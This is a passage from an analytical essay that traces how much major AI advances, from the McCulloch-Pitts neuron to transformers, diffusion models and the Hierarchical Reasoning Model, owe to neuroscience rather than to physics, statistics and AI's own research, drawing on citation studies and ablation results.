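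The best-known argument for ignoring the details of minds comes from Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. His 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* argues that the main lesson of 70 years of AI research is that general methods using more computation win in the end, by a large margin. Researchers tend to miss this because they think about projects lasting a few years, during which their computing power hardly changes. Over that time, the obvious way to improve a system is to build in what people know about the problem, which helps at first and is satisfying. But computation keeps getting cheaper. If the amount a dollar buys doubles every two years, the same budget buys 32 times as much after a decade, and methods that can use it overtake those that depend on human knowledge.

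Sutton's examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In each, researchers spent years encoding what experts knew, but systems based on massive search or learning later did better. Sutton concluded that researchers should build in only methods that let a system find things out for itself.

This lesson is a stronger objection to using cognitive science than to using neuroscience. If programmers write expectations about objects and goals into a machine by hand, they are adding the kind of human knowledge that Sutton warned against, although Lake and colleagues left open whether a machine should have these expectations from the start or learn them early. A learning rule from the brain would be a general method in Sutton's sense if it let a system learn better from more data and computation, and nothing in his essay counts against such a method. Sutton's early work on reinforcement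 learning drew on studies of how animals learn. Neuroscientists have also begun to apply the lesson to their own subject, and The Transmitter has asked nine experts about training large models on vast amounts of neural data instead of starting from simple theories.

### When engineers find the ideas themselves

Other sceptics think that ideas matter a lot but that AI researchers now produce the important ones without help. Their main evidence is the transformer, and the essay on the brain's lack of exclusive rights explains how little the transformer resembles a brain. Ten years ago, engineers processed language with recurrent networks, which read one word at a time and carry a memory forward, much as brains keep recent events in ongoing activity. These networks were hard to train because the correction for a mistake has to travel back through every earlier step. If the correction shrinks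 by 10 percent at each step, about half a percent is left after 50 steps.

A transformer drops the running memory. It takes in the whole text at once, labels each word with its position, and calculates how strongly each word relates to the others, so a correction can reach a distant word directly. Engineers call this calculation attention, but most cognitive neuroscientists use the word differently. The calculation also multiplies two sets of activity together, which would be awkward for neurons to do. Some engineers are returning to recurrent designs to save energy, but those don't closely follow real neural circuits either. On this account, the brain-like design was an obstacle, and engineers made progress when they gave it up.

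Renato Duarte takes a milder view in *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (The Transmitter, 2026), writing that recent achievements in AI owe neuroscience "surprisingly little" in their machinery and operating principles. Duarte still wants closer ties between the fields, and regards the brain as the only fully general intelligent system.

The claim that neuroscience's share is shrinking dates back to at least 2022. In *AI researchers announce NeuroAI agenda*, a LessWrong forum discussion of the manifesto, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that the relative importance of insights from neuroscience had been "consistently decaying over time" while simple systems improved with scale beyond what almost all sceptics expected. He noted that DeepMind had gradually stopped featuring neuroscience prominently in its public messages, probably because its major results did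 not depend on neuroscience.

Other participants replied that trends can reverse if the instruments improve, since far sharper brain recordings might yield a different kind of insight. Christiano agreed this was possible but thought the present trend still mattered. Participants also said that the signatories included senior people at leading laboratories, who could steer research towards the brain if they chose. Christiano answered that 27 people holding a view does not show that the view is spreading.

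Both sides could find support in a survey that Christiano cited. About 17 percent of researchers in language processing thought that scaling would solve practically any problem, while about 60 percent expected substantial results from linguistics or cognitive science to inspire one of the top five results in 2030. Christiano thought the 17 percent was higher than ever before and the 60 percent was probably a record low, but he had no earlier survey to compare them with. The prediction for 2030 is more useful because people will be able to check it.

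A falling share would not mean that neuroscience contributes less in total. Suppose, with invented numbers, that neuroscience inspired ten of 100 important AI papers in one decade and 30 of 1,000 in the next. Its share would have dropped from 10 to 3 percent, although the number of papers it inspired had tripled. One of the replies to Duarte on The Transmitter makes a similar argument, that the rising number of neuro-inspired AI papers is a substantial footprint. Neither the share nor the count can show how much those extra papers speed up AI.

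### The debate at the National Academies

The two sceptical arguments came up together at a March 2024 workshop of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science. *Exploring the Bidirectional Relationship Between Artificial Intelligence and Neuroscience* (2024) records the discussion. Ankit Patel, who holds posts in neuroscience and electrical engineering, said that engineers no longer need insights from neuroscience experiments to build powerful AI, only more data and processing power. He cited Sutton's essay in support, although the essay is about building human knowledge into AI systems, not experiments on brains.

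Patel concluded that neuroscience experiments meant to advance AI should face a higher bar for funding, and that reviewers should be sceptical when applicants promise such advances. Patel argued that neuroscientists would do better to work on treatments, such as deep brain stimulation for severe depression, and on the basic question of how simple neural networks learn. Patel thought that answers to that question could one day help people audit AI systems and trace their errors.

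Several people in the room disagreed with Patel, who conceded some points. The philosopher Patricia Churchland suggested that research on how the brain controls movement could help AI. Jonathan Cohen, a Princeton neuroscientist, asked which big questions in AI experiments should address. Patel and the computer scientist Ellie Pavlick both named the tendencies evolution has given people that make some things easier to learn. Patel also thought that studying how brains learn from few examples could lead to more efficient algorithms, and suggested training vision systems on large maps of how neurons respond to images. These suggestions are close to Zador's own proposals. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether a funder should pay for a brain experiment because the researchers proposing it say it will improve AI.

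Terrence Sejnowski, who later co-authored both reports from the 2025 workshop, argued that the two fields need places to meet, and gave DeepMind as an example. Pavlick objected to treating the relationship as a transaction, and added that this kind of work takes decades. That may be a good reason to fund the work, but it doesn't support the claim that the work will bring advanced AI sooner.

James DiCarlo, who studies vision, described a case where AI helped neuroscience instead. From around 2013, his group used AI engineering tools to build models that could recognise objects, and these models turned out to be the best available account of the brain's visual pathway. This fits the benefit that Hassabis and colleagues called validation, but neuroscience gained more from it than AI did.

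### Where the two views part

Advocates and sceptics give different histories of AI partly because they disagree about what counts as an influence. Zador and colleagues trace attention in transformers to the principle that the cortex directs its resources selectively, while sceptics think AI borrowed only the word. Citations alone cannot settle the disagreement, since engineers may use an idea without citing its origin or cite a brain study that did not influence their work. Another reply to Duarte suggests following the people who carried ideas between the fields. For each major advance, the useful questions are whether engineers relied on a specific finding about brains, and whether they would have reached the same method about as soon without it.

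The two views also predict different results in present-day tests. If brains use principles that machines lack, adding one to a system should make it outperform a rival with the same data and computation, and the advantage should last as both systems grow. Sutton's argument implies that an advantage from built-in knowledge will shrink with scale and may become a handicap. A brain-inspired part that helps only in small models would therefore support the sceptics.

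They disagree most about the size of any gain, which depends heavily on timing. One participant in the LessWrong discussion, who had a technical background in neuromorphic AI, guessed that conventional deep learning would reach human-level AI first because of its lead in scale, even if a more brain-like approach were far more efficient. A caption in The Transmitter's *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026), an interview with the neuroscientist David Sussillo, similarly suggests that AI may help neuroscience in the short term and that neuroscience may still have insights to offer AI in the long term. Zador and colleagues expect the more ambitious changes to how machines learn to take at least five years, so those changes could bring advanced AI forward only if present methods would take longer than that to reach it.

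## Where the main advances in AI came from

Zador and colleagues base their programme partly on the historical claim that the artificial neuron, convolutional networks, temporal-difference learning and attention were each "a specific computational insight extracted from a specific neuroscience finding". They cite two review articles, a workshop report and the 2022 manifesto in support, but none of the papers that introduced the methods. Those papers are better evidence, because inventors usually use them to explain what they were trying to do and whose work they used.

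When people trace an invention to another field, they may mean that it borrowed a mechanism, a problem or test, or an analogy. A mechanism is a working part, such as a rule, a circuit or an equation, that engineers take over and build. A problem or test is a task the other field had already posed, which gives engineers a goal but no method for reaching it. An analogy is a name or comparison that helps people describe a method without determining how it works. Borrowed mechanisms bear most directly on whether more neuroscience would speed up AI, because engineers would otherwise have had to invent them.

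The table applies these distinctions to ten advances. The ages run from the publication of the borrowed idea to its use in AI.

| Advance | What the inventors borrowed | From which field | Age of the idea | Did they name the source? | Kind of debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial neuron (1943) | All-or-none firing; symbolic logic | Physiology; logic | About 30 years | Yes, but they cited only the logic | Mechanism |
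| Perceptron (1958) | Learning by changing connections | Psychology and brain theory | 9 years | Yes | Mechanism |
| Convolutional networks (1980) | Layers of cells that each see a small area | Neuroscience | 18 years | Yes | Mechanism |
| Backpropagation (1986) | Nothing directly; the same calculation existed elsewhere | Control theory | About 25 years | No, others noticed later | Mechanism, reinvented |
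| Temporal-difference learning (1988) | Learning from changes in one's own predictions | Game-playing programs; psychology of conditioning | 29 and 16 years | Yes; the link to dopamine came later | Mechanism |
| Attention and the transformer (2014, 2017) | Matching words between languages; the word "attention" | Computational linguistics; psychology | About 20 years for word matching | Yes for word matching; no brain research | Problem and analogy |
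| Diffusion models (2015) | Destroying structure with noise, step by step | Physics | 18 to 66 years | Yes | Mechanism |
| Training from human feedback (2017) | A formula for choices between two options | Statistics and psychology | 65 and 60 years | Yes | Mechanism |
| Scaling laws (2020) | A comparison with the gas law | Physics | Nearly 200 years | Yes | Analogy |
| Reasoning trained by reinforcement learning (2025) | Trial-and-error learning; mathematics contests | Psychology, by way of AI; mathematics | Over a century for trial and error | Only the AI work and the contests | Second-hand mechanism; test |

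The artificial neuron, the perceptron and convolutional networks each took a mechanism from brain research, and the most recent of them dates from 1980. Nearly all later advances use networks of simple units with adjustable connections, so Zador and colleagues are right about neuroscience's role in the foundations of AI. But they are wrong that each leap came from neuroscience, and their list omits what AI took from physics and statistics.

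### Neurons and connections

The artificial neuron came from a collaboration between a neuropsychiatrist, Warren McCulloch, and a mathematician, Walter Pitts. Abraham's *(Physio)logical Circuits* traces how they came to work together. In *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (1943), McCulloch and Pitts assumed that a neuron either fires or does not, that it fires when enough of its inputs are active at the same moment, and that a single inhibitory input can stop it. Its firing then behaves like a statement that is true or false. A neuron with two inputs computes "and" if it needs both of them and "or" if one is enough. As an example, they designed a small network that reproduces the illusion that a cold object touched briefly to the skin feels hot.

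McCulloch and Pitts cited three works, all on logic, in the founding paper on neural networks. A citation study would therefore classify the paper as logic, although its opening pages describe synapses, thresholds and the speed of nerve impulses. McCulloch and Pitts took the physiology from common knowledge and simplified it heavily. They gave their network fixed connections, although they knew that learning changes the nervous system.

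Learning entered AI with the perceptron. *The Perceptron* (Rosenblatt, 1958) built on the work of the psychologist Donald Hebb, the economist Friedrich Hayek, who had also written a theory of the mind, and the British researchers Albert Uttley and Ross Ashby. From them Rosenblatt took the idea that the brain's connections are largely random at birth and that experience and reward then alter them. He objected to the logical approach because it requires an exact wiring diagram, and he used probability theory to analyse networks whose wiring is known only in outline. In his design, a "retina" of sensors connects at random to a layer of association cells, which drive response cells. Active cells gain strength, so the same picture becomes more likely to produce the same response.

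Rosenblatt was trying to explain the brain, and four years later he still called the perceptron "first and foremost a brain model, not an invention for pattern recognition" (Rosenblatt, 1962). His case fits the claim of Zador and colleagues better than any other. But he borrowed a theory rather than a finding, since neuroscientists did not record a lasting strengthening of connections in a mammal's brain until 1973.

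Convolutional networks go back to specific findings about the brain. Around 1960, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in the cat's visual cortex that respond to an edge in one small place, and others that respond to the same edge anywhere within a slightly larger area. In *Neocognitron*, Fukushima (1980) stacked layers of both kinds of cell so that his network could recognise a shape wherever it appeared. The abstract compares the network's structure to Hubel and Wiesel's model. Fukushima said in Asian Scientist's *The Maverick Who Gave Machines The Gift Of Sight* that the idea of shared connections came from research on how nerve fibres regrow between the eye and the optic tectum, a visual area of the brain, even after surgeons remove half of either one.

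Sharing connections greatly reduces the number of weights a network has to learn. For an image of 100 by 100 points, a network needs 250,000 weights per feature if every position has its own detector for a patch of 5 by 5 points, but only 25 if all positions share one detector. LeCun, Bottou and colleagues (1998) trained networks of this type by backpropagation and put them into a commercial system that read several million checks a day. The version that worked in practice combined a mechanism from neuroscience with one that had no basis in the brain.

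### Learning from errors

Backpropagation works out how much each connection in a network contributed to an error. It uses the chain rule of calculus to pass the error back from the output, layer by layer. Each connection then changes slightly in the direction that reduces the error. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made the method famous in a 1986 paper in *Nature*, where they acknowledged that the procedure, in its form at the time, was not a plausible model of learning in brains.

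Around 1960, control engineers used the same backward calculation as backpropagation to find the best flight paths for aircraft and rockets. Seppo Linnainmaa described a general version for computer programs in 1970, and Paul Werbos proposed it for neural networks in the 1970s. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams apparently reached it without drawing on this work, and others pointed out the connection afterwards. When several people find a method independently, it would probably have been found at about the same time without any one of them. Closer contact between AI researchers and control theorists might have brought it to neural networks ten or twenty years earlier, although computers of the 1960s could not have trained networks of a useful size.

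Cognitive science contributed to backpropagation by supplying the problem, while the mechanism came from calculus. The team crossed fields. Rumelhart was a psychologist, he and Williams worked at an institute for cognitive science in San Diego, and Hinton had studied psychology before turning to AI. They wanted to know how a network could form its own internal representations of the world, which was a psychologist's question.

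Temporal-difference learning, or TD learning, teaches a system to predict by comparing its successive predictions. Richard Sutton introduced it in a 1988 paper with the example of a forecaster who predicts every day whether it will rain on Saturday. If the forecast is 50 percent on Monday and 75 percent on Tuesday, the forecaster can already raise the estimate for days like Monday, without waiting for Saturday. The rule in its usual form is

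V(s) ← V(s) + α [r + γ V(s′) − V(s)]

V(s) is the prediction in the present situation, V(s′) is the prediction in the next one, r is any reward received in between, γ is a discount on later rewards, and α sets the size of the correction. With no reward, no discount and α set to 0.1, Monday's prediction of 0.50 rises by a tenth of the difference between the two predictions, to 0.525.

Sutton credited earlier AI work, including Arthur Samuel's checkers program from the 1950s. He and Andrew Barto had also developed the idea as a theory of how animals learn to expect food after a signal, building on a 1972 model by the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner. The link to neuroscience came later, in the mid-1990s, when researchers including Terrence Sejnowski noticed that Wolfram Schultz's recordings of dopamine neurons in monkeys resembled the bracketed term in the rule. By then a TD program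 was playing backgammon at close to the level of the best human players.

Zador and colleagues write that Sutton and Barto had "independently formalized" this signal, but two sentences later they count TD learning among the insights that engineers extracted from neuroscience. These statements contradict each other, and the dates support the first. Psychology did contribute, by giving Sutton and Barto a well-studied problem and the starting point for a rule.

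### Attention and the transformer

Attention began as a solution to a problem in machine translation. Early translation networks compressed each sentence into a fixed-length list of numbers, and their quality fell as sentences grew longer. In 2014, Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio let the network calculate, for each word it produced, how much weight to give each source word. They described this as aligning the two sentences, a task that computational linguists had worked on since around 1990. They used the word "attention" as an intuitive description and did not rely on brain research. The 2017 transformer paper by Ashish Vaswani and colleagues likewise cites work in machine learning and language processing.

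Zador and colleagues say the cortex allocates its computation selectively. A standard transformer instead compares every word with every other, so a text of 1,000 words takes about a million comparisons in each attention calculation, and an irrelevant word takes as much computation as an important one. The network selects only afterwards, by giving low weight to some of the results. Engineers have since designed attention that skips most comparisons, mainly to save memory and time.

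Advocates of interdisciplinary research could make a better case from the networks that Hinton and others built around 2010, which process one small part of an image at a time and select which part to process next, as the eye does. These networks drew on research into vision, but the attention calculation in language models did not develop from them.

### Debts to physics and statistics

Diffusion models, which generate most AI images, owe more to an outside field than any other recent advance in the table. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and three colleagues introduced them in 2015 in a paper with "nonequilibrium thermodynamics" in its title. The method adds a little random noise to an image, repeats this until only noise is left, and trains a network to undo one step at a time. The trained network can start from pure noise and work backwards to a new image. Because the steps are small, each backward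 step has the same simple mathematical form as a forward one, as the mathematician William Feller showed for diffusion in 1949. So the network has to learn only a few numbers per step instead of an arbitrary transformation.

Yang Song and Stefano Ermon reached a closely related method in 2019 by another route, combining a statistical technique with an equation that physicists use for particles jostled by heat. Without the 2015 paper, AI would probably still have had something like diffusion models by about 2020, but it would probably have needed physics to get there. Surya Ganguli, one of Sohl-Dickstein's co-authors, trained as a physicist and later signed the 2022 NeuroAI manifesto. The 2015 paper is an example of the expeditions that Shi and Evans found so successful.

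Training from human feedback depends on an old formula for choices. In 2017, Paul Christiano, who later doubted that neuroscience's influence on AI would recover, and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed people two short clips of a simulated robot and asked which was better. To turn the answers into a numerical reward, they assumed that the chance of someone preferring clip A to clip B is

e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B))

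where r_A and r_B are the total rewards the system assigns to the two clips. If the rewards are 2 and 1, people should prefer A about 73 percent of the time. The system adjusts its rewards until these predictions match what people chose. Christiano and colleagues credited the formula to the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952, and to the psychologists Duncan Luce and Roger Shepard, and noted its similarity to chess ratings. Companies later used the same method to make language models follow instructions.

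Scaling laws drew less on other fields. In 2020, Jared Kaplan, a theoretical physicist, and colleagues at OpenAI showed that a language model's prediction error falls along a smooth curve as its training computation grows. Each tenfold increase lowered the error by about 11 percent. They compared this relationship to the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas without tracking its molecules. The comparison explains why a physicist might look for such a law, but machine-learning researchers had already fitted similar curves to learning systems in the 1990s.

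Reasoning models learn by trial and error. To train its R1 model, the Chinese company DeepSeek had a language model write out its reasoning on problems with checkable answers, and rewarded it when the final answer was right. In a version trained only this way, the model's score on a US mathematics contest rose from about 16 to 71 percent. The training rule is based on one published in 1992 by Williams, who also worked on the backpropagation paper. Psychologists had studied trial-and-error learning since Edward Thorndike put cats in puzzle boxes in the 1890s, but DeepSeek's engineers learned the method from AI textbooks.

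Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that reinforcement learning started to work on language models largely because the models had become good enough to earn some reward from the start. A model that solves a problem once in a million attempts will almost never succeed in 1,000 tries, so it has nothing to learn from. One that solves it once in ten attempts will succeed about 100 times. Reinforcement learning had been available for decades, and better training data and larger models made it useful for language models.

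### Old ideas from industrial laboratories

Only one of the main outside ideas in the table, the one behind the perceptron, was less than 15 years old when AI researchers took it up. AI has mostly drawn on mature ideas that engineers could read about in textbooks, which weighs against expecting quick results from new brain research. This pattern may also mean that other fields' older literature contains useful ideas AI researchers haven't read, in which case training them more broadly could bring results faster than new experiments on brains.

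Companies have produced original ideas throughout AI's history, and an argument for funding universities should not depend on denying that. Zador and colleagues also write that the perceptron, convolutional networks and the transformer all came from academic research, and that "Industry scaled them but did not generate them", but the addresses on the papers contradict this. Rosenblatt developed the perceptron with Navy money at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, a contract research laboratory that the university owned. Fukushima, whose work led to convolutional networks, worked for Japan's public broadcaster, and nearly all of Vaswani's team, which introduced the transformer, worked at Google. Sutton wrote his 1988 paper on temporal-difference learning at a telephone company's laboratories. Universities did produce the brain research behind the perceptron and convolutional networks, as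 well as backpropagation and diffusion models.

Later writers sometimes credit neuroscience for an idea that its inventors explained differently. The Transmitter says that dropout, which switches off random units during training, draws on the brain's use of random processes. The inventors' 2014 paper instead cites a theory of why sexual reproduction evolved. In that theory, sex breaks up sets of genes, so each gene has to be useful in many combinations. By the inventors' account, dropout borrows from evolutionary biology by analogy, since it forces each unit to be useful alongside different partners.

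### Which fields AI papers cite

Ten hand-picked advances are a small sample, and citation studies cover far more papers. *The evolution of citation graphs in artificial intelligence research* (Frank, Wang and colleagues, 2019) used Microsoft Academic Graph to follow AI from 1950. It found that early AI researchers drew strongly on philosophy, geography and art, while modern ones cite mathematics and computer science most. The same team's summary, *Evolution of AI*, adds that AI relies less on psychology and cognitive science than it used to.

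The interest in geography and art is surprising, and may partly come from the software that assigns topics to papers in the database. *A Dynamical Cartography of the Epistemic Diffusion of Artificial Intelligence in Neuroscience* (2025) found AI-related neuroscience papers labeled "Marketing and artificial intelligence". The declining share of psychology and cognitive science is more believable because it fits the evidence in the original papers.

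AI once drew heavily on cognitive science. *The Import and Export of Cognitive Science* (2009) reports 442 citations in 1988 to articles in the journal *Cognitive Science*. AI journals made 111 of them, more than any other group of journals, including those on cognition, which made 101. Journals in AI and computer science also cited *Cognitive Science* more than it cited them. In 1988 many AI researchers were still writing down the rules that people seemed to follow when they reasoned, and psychology was an obvious source for them. Cognitive science lost this role when AI turned to methods that learn from data.

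Mathematics and physics have become more useful to computing as a whole. *The rise and rise of interdisciplinary research* (Hazra et al., 2019) found that when computer scientists cite mathematics, they mostly cite combinatorics, probability and numerical analysis, and when they cite physics, they mostly cite quantum physics and statistical mechanics. AI's diffusion models came from statistical mechanics. Computer scientists also tended to cite older work in both fields, while mathematicians and physicists cited recent work in computer science. The ages in the table show the same preference for older ideas.

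Ideas also spread unevenly in the opposite direction. *A Dynamical Cartography* measured how widely citations to each neuroscience paper spread across the field's subfields, and found that citations to AI-related papers have spread less widely than citations to other papers since the 1990s. *Epistemic integration and social segregation of AI in neuroscience* (2023) found that AI-related neuroscience papers regularly cite computer science, physics, statistics and engineering. Researchers who work on both subjects seem to form a partly separate community within neuroscience, which would make it harder for most neuroscientists to learn what AI researchers need, and for AI researchers to learn about findings from the rest of neuroscience.

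Citations miss old influences most. Hardly anyone who trains a neural network still cites Hebb or Hubel and Wiesel, so we would expect the share of citations to brain research to fall whether or not its early influence persists. The studies are better evidence about new influence from brain research, which seems to have declined.

### Disruption within AI

If AI's major advances came from convergence with neuroscience, one might expect AI research to have become less disruptive as links between the two fields weakened. The inventory by Wu and colleagues includes five studies of disruption in AI.

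| Study | Material | Trend in disruption |
|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues (2024), conference paper | 646,100 papers, 1950–2019 | Fell until 2014, then rose |
| Tang and colleagues (2024), journal article | 665,000 papers, 1961–2023, scored by meaning instead of citations | Fell |
| Van Zutphen (2023) | Papers on AI, 1980–2020 | Fell in the most recent years |
| Cao and Cai (2026) | US patents on AI, 1976–2020 | Fell over the past two decades in nearly every subcategory |
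| Jurowetzki and colleagues (2025) | 1.7 million papers by 143,000 researchers, 2000–2021 | Individual researchers became less disruptive after moving to industry |

The rise after 2014 is plausible because it coincides with the spread of deep learning, which displaced many older methods. It came when AI was relying on its own ideas more than ever. But papers from the last few years of that study had little time to gather citations, and the index has all the faults that make comparisons over time unreliable. The study that scored papers by meaning avoids the problems with citations and still found a decline. The patents may have become less disruptive because companies were applying deep learning to products, which improves existing technology rather than replacing it.

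Jurowetzki and colleagues found that researchers increasingly move from universities to companies, and that their work becomes less cited, less novel and less disruptive the longer they stay there. Several of the largest advances in the table nonetheless came from companies. The two are compatible because the study describes the average researcher who moves, while the table lists a few exceptional results. Companies also keep much of their best work secret. For example, OpenAI released its first reasoning model in 2024 without publishing how it had trained the model, so the training method could not raise its researchers' disruption scores.

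Other fields also borrow ideas from AI. Between 2001 and 2020, economics papers that used machine learning were more disruptive than other economics papers, and the gap widened after 2010. None of the studies of AI itself compares papers that borrow from other fields with papers that do not, so they cannot show whether borrowing helped.

### Named innovations since 2012

Ablations, which remove one part of a system at a time, measure more directly what an innovation contributed. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) ran ablations on language models in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* and measured the results as compute-equivalent gains. If an old method needs 100 units of computation to reach a given level of performance and a new one needs 10, the gain is tenfold.

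They compared transformers with the older long short-term memory networks (LSTMs). The gain grew with the scale of training, from about eightfold at one low level of performance to 29-fold at a higher one. They extrapolate it to 77-fold at the scale of 2017 and 352-fold at the scale of 2023. The table divides the total gain of about 3,360-fold between 2012 and 2023 into shares, which are calculated from logarithms because the gains multiply.

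| Innovation | Gain at 2023 scale | Share of total | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| From LSTM to the early transformer | 352-fold | 72% | AI research on translation |
| Better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7-fold | 16% | AI researchers correcting their own scaling laws |
| Everything else in the study | 2.6-fold | 12% | Mostly AI research |

The last row includes changes to activation functions, normalization, word positions, learning-rate schedules and optimizers, and none of them even doubled efficiency. Some have no theory behind them, from any field. Noam Shazeer, who introduced a popular activation function in 2020, offered no explanation for its success and attributed it to "divine benevolence". An automated search through candidate formulas had found part of that function.

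The clearest link with cognitive science in this row is the mixture of experts, in which a network sends each input to a few specialised parts rather than the whole network. Robert Jacobs and Michael Jordan, who were working in a department of brain and cognitive sciences, developed it in 1991 with Hinton and Steven Nowlan. Gundlach and colleagues use an estimate from other studies that it doubles efficiency. Even if the whole doubling were attributed to cognitive science, it would be about 9 percent of the total on the logarithmic scale.

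These figures depend on a long extrapolation. Gundlach and colleagues trained models of at most 29 million connection weights, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that they project the results across about five orders of magnitude of computation. The transformer's share could change considerably if the trend changes over that range. The study also starts from 2012, when neural networks and backpropagation already existed, so it cannot measure the contributions of Hebb or Rosenblatt. It can show that no recent idea from neuroscience is among the innovations that reduced the computation needed to train large language models.

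Better data may have mattered even more than better designs. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models on every combination of seven design recipes and seven text collections, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. The newest text collection gave a 12-fold gain in efficiency over the oldest, and the newest design gave a 3.7-fold gain. Together they raised efficiency about 15-fold over the six years, or 57 percent a year, well short of the 44-fold gain that multiplying them would give. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar shortfall among their own innovations, which gave a 7.9-fold gain together, while their separate gains multiplied to 21.7-fold.

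The data gains came from engineering. The 2019 collection kept web pages that enough Reddit users had voted for, while recent ones cover the whole web and use a trained classifier to predict which pages will improve a model. Patel and Han warn that careful filtering probably helps small models most. They also warn that many design changes mattered because they let engineers train much larger models without failure, a benefit that a measure of efficiency does not capture. Epoch AI adds distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs. An early example kept 97 percent of the larger model's capabilities with 3 percent of the computation. Machine-learning researchers developed distillation themselves, although they describe it with an analogy from education, calling the large model the teacher and the small one the student.

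Neither study covers anything after pretraining, the phase in which a model learns from text. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models improved performance as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining computation, though reasoning models need more computation each time someone uses them. Patel and Han think much of the progress of the past two years came from reinforcement learning. If so, AI's latest gains owe something to the psychology of learning, through a rule that AI researchers had been refining for more than thirty years. Millidge's other recent examples support the case for neuroscience less. One is Muon, a method for adjusting a network's weights during training, which uses a procedure that numerical analysts published around 1970.

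## Do brain-inspired designs beat plain ones in tests?

None of the innovations known to have made language models much cheaper to train is a recent idea from neuroscience. Engineers still build systems modelled on the brain, and some score remarkably well for their size. But a high score alone doesn't show that the brain-inspired design is the reason, because these systems usually differ from their rivals in other ways, such as how long they train or how much computation they use for each answer.

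An ablation, which removes part of a system and tests it again, can isolate the effect of the brain-inspired part. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system with a module modelled on the hippocampus scores 60 on a test and an ordinary network scores 45. If the system still scores 58 without the module, the module contributed only two of the 15 points. Engineers can also replace the module with a plain component. If the score holds, the module was useful, but they could have got the same benefit without studying the brain. Ablations can mislead, though, because engineers tune a system with all its parts in place and may not retune it after removing one.

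### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presented the HRM, a small puzzle-solving network that attracted millions of views online. Most of the team worked at the company Sapient Intelligence in Singapore. They started from three observations about the brain: higher areas of the cortex take in information over longer periods than lower ones, the levels run at different rhythms, and feedback connections let the brain refine an answer repeatedly.

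The HRM accordingly has two modules, both small transformers. The low-level module L updates its state often and the high-level module H updates its state less often:

z_L ← f_L(z_L + z_H + x)

z_H ← f_H(z_L + z_H)

Here x is the puzzle, z_L and z_H are the two states, and f_L and f_H are the two networks. In the puzzle tests, L runs twice for every update of H, and this cycle happens twice, so one pass takes six steps. The HRM can make up to 16 passes, each starting from where the last one stopped. Each network has four layers, so an answer can go through 6 × 4 × 16 = 384 layers of computation, although the HRM has only 27 million weights. Wang and colleagues describe H as a slow planner and L as the fast worker it guides.

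Trained on about 1,000 examples and no text, the HRM solved 55.0 percent of very hard Sudokus and found the shortest path in 74.5 percent of large mazes. The language models in the comparison solved none of the Sudokus or mazes. The HRM also scored 40.3 percent on ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract visual puzzles, while OpenAI's o3-mini-high scored 34.5 percent. The "nearly perfect performance" on Sudoku reported in the abstract came from a version trained on 3.8 million puzzles.

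As a control, Wang and colleagues tested an ordinary transformer of the same size, which scored 21.0 percent on ARC-AGI-1, about half the HRM's score. But the HRM had both the two-speed design and the repeated passes, so the comparison can't show which of them raised the score.

They also compared the trained HRM with the mouse cortex, using the participation ratio, which measures how many independent directions a network's activity varies in:

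(sum of λ_i)² / (sum of λ_i²)

Each λ_i is the amount of variation in one direction. Equal variation in three directions gives 3² / 3 = 3, while variations of 10, 1 and 1 give 144 / 102, or about 1.4. The ratio was 89.95 for H and 30.22 for L, a nearly threefold difference. In mice, it is about 2.25 times as high in higher brain areas as in lower ones. An untrained HRM showed no such gap between H and L. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is only correlational. Another explanation may be that H's state holds the current answer, which would make it vary more as the network solves more different puzzles.

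### What the ablations found

ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the ARC benchmarks, tested the HRM on hidden puzzles and then analyzed its components. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports that the model scored 32 percent on ARC-AGI-1, which ARC Prize considered impressive for such a small model, and 2 percent on the harder ARC-AGI-2.

ARC Prize then replaced the two-speed core with an ordinary transformer of the same size and kept everything else, including the repeated passes. The transformer came within about five points of the HRM. When both made only one pass, they were level. The HRM's small lead may be partly due to its extra computation.

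The repeated passes made far more difference. Allowing a second pass during training added 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled the score. Most of the benefit came from training with repeated passes. A model trained with 16 passes but limited to one in the test still scored more than 15 points higher than a model trained with one.

The HRM also learned less about puzzles in general than its scores suggest. It trains on the worked examples of the test puzzles, without their final answers, and learns a label for each puzzle, so it cannot attempt a puzzle whose label it has never seen. When ARC Prize removed the 560 other puzzles from the training set, the HRM still scored 31 percent.

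In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) dropped the biology and treated H's state as the current answer and L's state as working notes. A single two-layer network can update both. The resulting Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) beat the HRM on all four tests with about a quarter of the weights.

| Model | Weights | Sudoku | Maze | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 27 million | 0% | 0% | 21.0% | 0% |
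| HRM | 27 million | 55.0% | 74.5% | 40.3% | 5.0% |
| TRM | 7 million | 74.7% | 85.3% | 44.6% | 7.8% |

A version of the TRM without attention reached 87.4 percent on Sudoku but solved no mazes. Jolicoeur-Martineau used this version to test the model's parts one by one. These tests and ARC Prize's results show how well each of the HRM's biological ideas worked.

| Part of the HRM | Biological reason | What happened in tests |
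|---|---|---|
| Two networks at different speeds | Higher cortical areas work more slowly | Added about 3 points on ARC-AGI-1; on Sudoku, one shared network beat two by 5 points |
| Repeated passes, with a correction after each during training | Feedback connections, and rhythms that control when the brain learns | Doubled the score on ARC-AGI-1 |
| Learning only from the last step of each network | The brain probably can't store its whole history of activity | Learning from a full cycle of steps raised the Sudoku score from 56.5 to 87.4 percent |

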